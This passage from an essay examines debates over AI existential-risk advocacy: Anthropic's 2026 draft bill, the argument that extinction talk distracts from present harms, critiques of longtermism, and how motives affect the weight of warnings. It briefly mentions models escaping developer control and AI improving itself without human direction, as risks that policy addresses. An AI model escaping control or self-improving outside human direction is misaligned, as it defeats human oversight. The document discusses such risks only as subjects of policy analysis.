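In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators would test the models, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment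 didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

The draft infuriated AI safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from two members of Congress, and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. It seemed to him that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety. He feared that passing a weak law now would make a stronger one less likely later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised changes.

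Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft, saying that the company had been advocating the ideas for months, that congressional offices had asked to see them as a bill, and that the text didn't include everything Anthropic would eventually like in law. Some ideas, such as those in an essay on pacing by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, were too new to have been turned into legislative language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a draft bill needn't contain everything a company wants, but thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic would offer this one as a starting point.

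The episode supports the story about weak rules much better than the one about strict rules. Compulsory evaluations might still burden small companies more than large ones, but the main complaint was that the bill required too little of everybody. The episode is also a reason to be careful with Anthropic's statements about what laws are needed, since the company has a direct interest in those laws.

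The charge is much less damaging to people who worry about extinction. Many of the bill's angriest opponents were AI safety advocates, the people accused of doing the companies' work for them. If their worry were mainly a tool of the industry, they would have had little reason to attack a leading AI company for making dangerous models too hard to stop.

### Attention taken from present harms

In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". They and others are concerned about harms such as biased decisions about jobs and benefits, invasions of privacy, and misinformation. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher whom Sætra and Danaher quote, gives the simplest reason for concern, which is that research money and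 attention are limited.

*The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, blames longtermism in particular. It argues that longtermists weigh future effects the same as present ones, so the worst possible outcome in the very far future outweighs everything else. As a result, it says, they neglect climate change, pandemics and AI's potential benefits, and would rather discuss extinction than regulate the systems that hospitals and employers use now.

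This describes few of the people who prioritise AI safety. Most of them expect the danger within decades, and some within a few years. Longtermists also work on pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case doesn't depend on the zero discount rate that CEPS criticises. The commentary has a better point about policies that would slow AI down, because these have downsides for people alive now, and a government that cared only about survival would ignore them.

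Experiments can partly answer whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

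The headlines about extinction made participants rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third could easily have been chance.

One result in the second experiment went the other way, with people who had read about extinction rating the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with so many tests a few will look significant by luck. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A reader who had seen only this experiment could reasonably have suspected a distraction effect.

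The third, larger experiment used the same question and found a rise of 0.11 points. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but one as large as in the second experiment is unlikely. People in all groups also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, so the headlines had not persuaded them to treat extinction as the main problem.

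These are good experiments on how five headlines affect one person's opinions, but critics are usually more worried about institutions. A survey respondent can rate every danger as serious, while a parliamentary committee has limited days for hearings and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction, and lists research funding and regulators' attention among the open questions.

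The evidence on institutions is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also cite a 2023 analysis which found that public interest in AI ethics, and funding for organisations that work on it, had held steady or grown. These examples show that lawmakers can deal with present harms while other people talk about extinction, but not what lawmakers would have done without that talk. The funding evidence also predates most of the growth in AI safety spending.

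Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are likely. Removing biased or abusive text from training data, for example, might greatly reduce present harms without reducing the risk of extinction. Other measures, such as requiring outside audits of AI systems, help with both. Sætra and Danaher compare the situation to that of a chemical company that faces toxic spills now and the end of its business model later, and a competent board would plan for both.

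The charge of distraction can also serve the interests of those who make it. Nick Clegg said that current problems with AI deserve our full attention when he was a senior executive at Meta, which develops AI. Meta would presumably rather answer questions about labelling fake images than about whether it should be allowed to build more powerful systems. Clegg may still be right, and so may Swoboda and colleagues, although one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk.

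### Who sets the priorities

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, make the most careful case that longtermism gives a few people too much power. They worked at two university institutes in the field they criticise. They argue that the field's dominant approach combines longtermism with total utilitarianism and transhumanism, which favours using technology to go beyond human limits. Few people hold all three views. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians, and in a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of respondents were men.

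The money also comes from a small group. Elon Musk gave $10 million to launch the Future of Life Institute, and Vitalik Buterin, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, supported a $25 million AI safety programme at the institute. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for work on risks from AI, though not all of that work concerned existential risk. Cremer and Kemp call it undemocratic to tie a subject that affects all of humanity to the beliefs of a powerful minority.

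Cremer and Kemp think this affects which policies researchers recommend. Anyone who agrees with Bostrom that permanent technological stagnation would be an existential catastrophe has a reason to look for safer ways of building AI and to dismiss proposals to stop, which suits people who want to build it. They point out that Ord's *The Precipice* calls AI the largest existential risk of the century, yet recommends research on making it safe rather than delaying it or putting it under democratic control. They would rather have citizens deliberate about which risks are worth taking.

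Gebru and Torres group longtermism and effective altruism with five other movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and trace the ideals behind the effort to build human-level AI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argue that discriminatory attitudes from that movement survive and lead to AI systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that these movements share some assumptions but disagree about much else. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths. Many people who worry about AI have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about facts, because anyone who believed that AI might kill everyone within thirty years would worry about it, whatever their philosophy.

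That is true of the danger to people alive now, but it doesn't adequately answer Cremer and Kemp. In the earlier calculations, a donor's philosophy can change the break-even risk from 0.3% to 1 in 4 million, so it matters whose philosophy guides the spending. Brennan's example of Yudkowsky answers them better, since it shows that worry about existential risk can lead someone to oppose the technology completely.

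The history of eugenics is a poor guide to whether AI is dangerous. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two leading eugenicists, developed much of the statistics of correlation, which epidemiologists rightly still use. The history would matter more if someone showed that a particular judgement, such as one about which future people would have the best lives, still relied on eugenicist prejudices.

Cremer and Kemp accept that being unrepresentative doesn't make a view wrong, and that most people would want to avoid extinction. Their objection is therefore strongest against the other outcomes that count as existential catastrophes, such as a comfortable future without much new technology, and against harsh measures to prevent them. They cite Bostrom's discussion of surveilling the whole population. Their objection is weaker against a donor who pays for safety research with their own money. Rich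 people also choose which diseases to fight in poor countries, and anyone who objects to their power over AI research should object to that too.

Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction, as longtermists do, to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% among people prompted to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77% when people were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Such large shifts suggest that many people have no settled view, so neither longtermists nor their critics can confidently claim to speak for the public.

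### Leaving the future out of it

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should keep the far future out of most of their political arguments. Most citizens care only to a limited extent about whether future generations exist, so Shulman and Thornley call a policy that demands extreme sacrifices for them "democratically unacceptable". They advise longtermists to ask governments for the spending that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies.

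They would allow one addition to the benefits, which is what economists find people would pay to honour their moral commitments, such as protecting a wilderness they will never visit. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges. Longtermists could argue openly for their view in the hope of increasing that amount.

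Shulman and Thornley care a great deal about the far future but recommend a policy that mostly ignores it, which may seem suspicious. They say this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one, because the best projects pass the cost-benefit test anyway and further spending achieves much less.

They give no figures for "almost as much", and whether the claim holds depends on how quickly the returns to spending fall. Suppose every doubling of spending reduces the risk by the same amount, as Todd guessed. Raising AI safety spending from $100 million a year to $1 billion takes 3.3 doublings. Raising it from there to $100 billion, as a convinced longtermist might want, takes another 6.6, so it would reduce the risk by twice as much as the first increase. Their claim is true only if returns fall considerably faster than that. This is possible, but a longtermist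 who follows their advice may be giving up more risk reduction than they suggest.

Lifland doubted that AI safety would be the top priority if future people were not counted, so presenting it as if it would be seemed to him somewhat dishonest. This bothered him most when the audience was people who might devote their careers to the work, because he thought they should do it for coherent reasons. He was less sure about donors, and even less sure about policymakers. As a compromise, Todd suggested beginning with the danger that may come soon, since it is the most important message, and mentioning the longer future a little later as a further reason.

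Shulman and Thornley have a fair defence against the charge of dishonesty. They published their advice under their own names in a book called *Essays on Longtermism*, so they are hardly hiding their views. People in politics often appeal to reasons that others share. A Christian who supports a hospital because of her faith can honestly tell a council how many lives it will save, as long as the number is right.

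When a project longtermists favour fails the shared cost-benefit test, their response shows whether they used the test honestly. Someone who used it only to persuade others will look for another argument. Shulman and Thornley say that longtermists should accept the result and not lobby privately for more than the test supports. Their reasons are that longtermists ought to respect what their fellow citizens want, and that citizens who suspect them of planning to sacrifice the present for the future will refuse to work with them.

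Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written a lot about effective altruism, named a related problem "suspicious convergence" in a 2016 essay. In his example, a man argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When he hears that his listener cares more about human welfare, he replies that it is the best way to promote that too. He could be right, but different aims usually have different best means. If someone ranked the same 100 projects for each aim and the two rankings were unrelated, the same project would come first in both only one time in 100. More likely, the man had already decided to support the opera.

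The rankings for AI safety are clearly related, because a catastrophe that kills everyone is terrible for present and future people alike. The suspicion also depends on how much someone claims. It is unsurprising that a project helps the far future and also passes a government's cost-benefit test, since many projects can pass. It would be much more surprising if AI safety were the *best* use of money whether or not future people count. Anyone who claims this should be able to name some recommendations that would change if future people didn't count. Several would, including advice on whether to build refuges and how many years to delay a launch for safety.

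Critics can have the same problem. A critic may believe that the risk is imaginary, that discussing it is harmful and that the people who discuss it are corrupt. All three beliefs are convenient, and each needs its own evidence.

### What people said in 2026

The best-known warnings of 2026 mostly follow Shulman and Thornley's advice, though the speakers may not have heard of it. Coxon wrote of "our lives", and said that the people building AI believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade. Hubinger supported him, giving his own estimate of more than 10% for the next decade. Neither statement depends on a premise about future generations. Anthropic's draft bill doesn't even depend on the risk of a global catastrophe, since its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is far below any definition of one.

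On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might be close to a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. An agreement with no end date would protect later generations too, but he described a near-term danger, which people can take seriously without any view about the far future.

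The wording of these warnings is almost no evidence about whether the speakers are concealing longtermist views, since a person who sincerely expected everyone to die within ten years would talk in the same way. The wording does show that a critic who refutes longtermism has not yet answered the warnings, because they depend on claims about how soon the danger will come and how large it is.

### What a motive can show

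A person's motive affects how strongly their word counts as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is very dangerous, and then hears a warning from a researcher at an AI company. If the researcher would give the warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, hearing it should raise the reader's estimate to 25%. If the researcher profits from alarm and would give the warning 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real, the warning is not evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 10% rather than fall.

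For the same reason, warnings deserve more weight when the speaker sacrifices something to give them. Coxon gave up his job, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Their departures are good evidence that they are sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right, because people who join AI companies tend to have high expectations of the technology and can sincerely share the same mistake.

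Sætra and Danaher recommend keeping the evaluation of a risk separate from the politics of talking about it. That is easy when the evidence is public. A reader can check a trial of mosquito nets without knowing why the researcher cares about malaria, and can examine the steps in Carlsmith's argument without asking who paid him to write it. But the probabilities he gave those steps are his own judgements, so a reader who relies on them must partly trust him.

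Motives therefore matter most for the inputs with the least evidence. Many estimates of the probability of catastrophe come from people with no stake in AI safety, including the superforecasters and many of the researchers in the 2023 survey. Estimates of how much safety work reduces the risk come mostly from people who do it, fund it or advise others to take it up. They may be honest, but few people conclude that their own work achieves nothing, and no trial can show whether the estimates are too high. A funder could ask outside forecasters to estimate the effect of a particular grant, and pay some of them to argue that it would have no effect.
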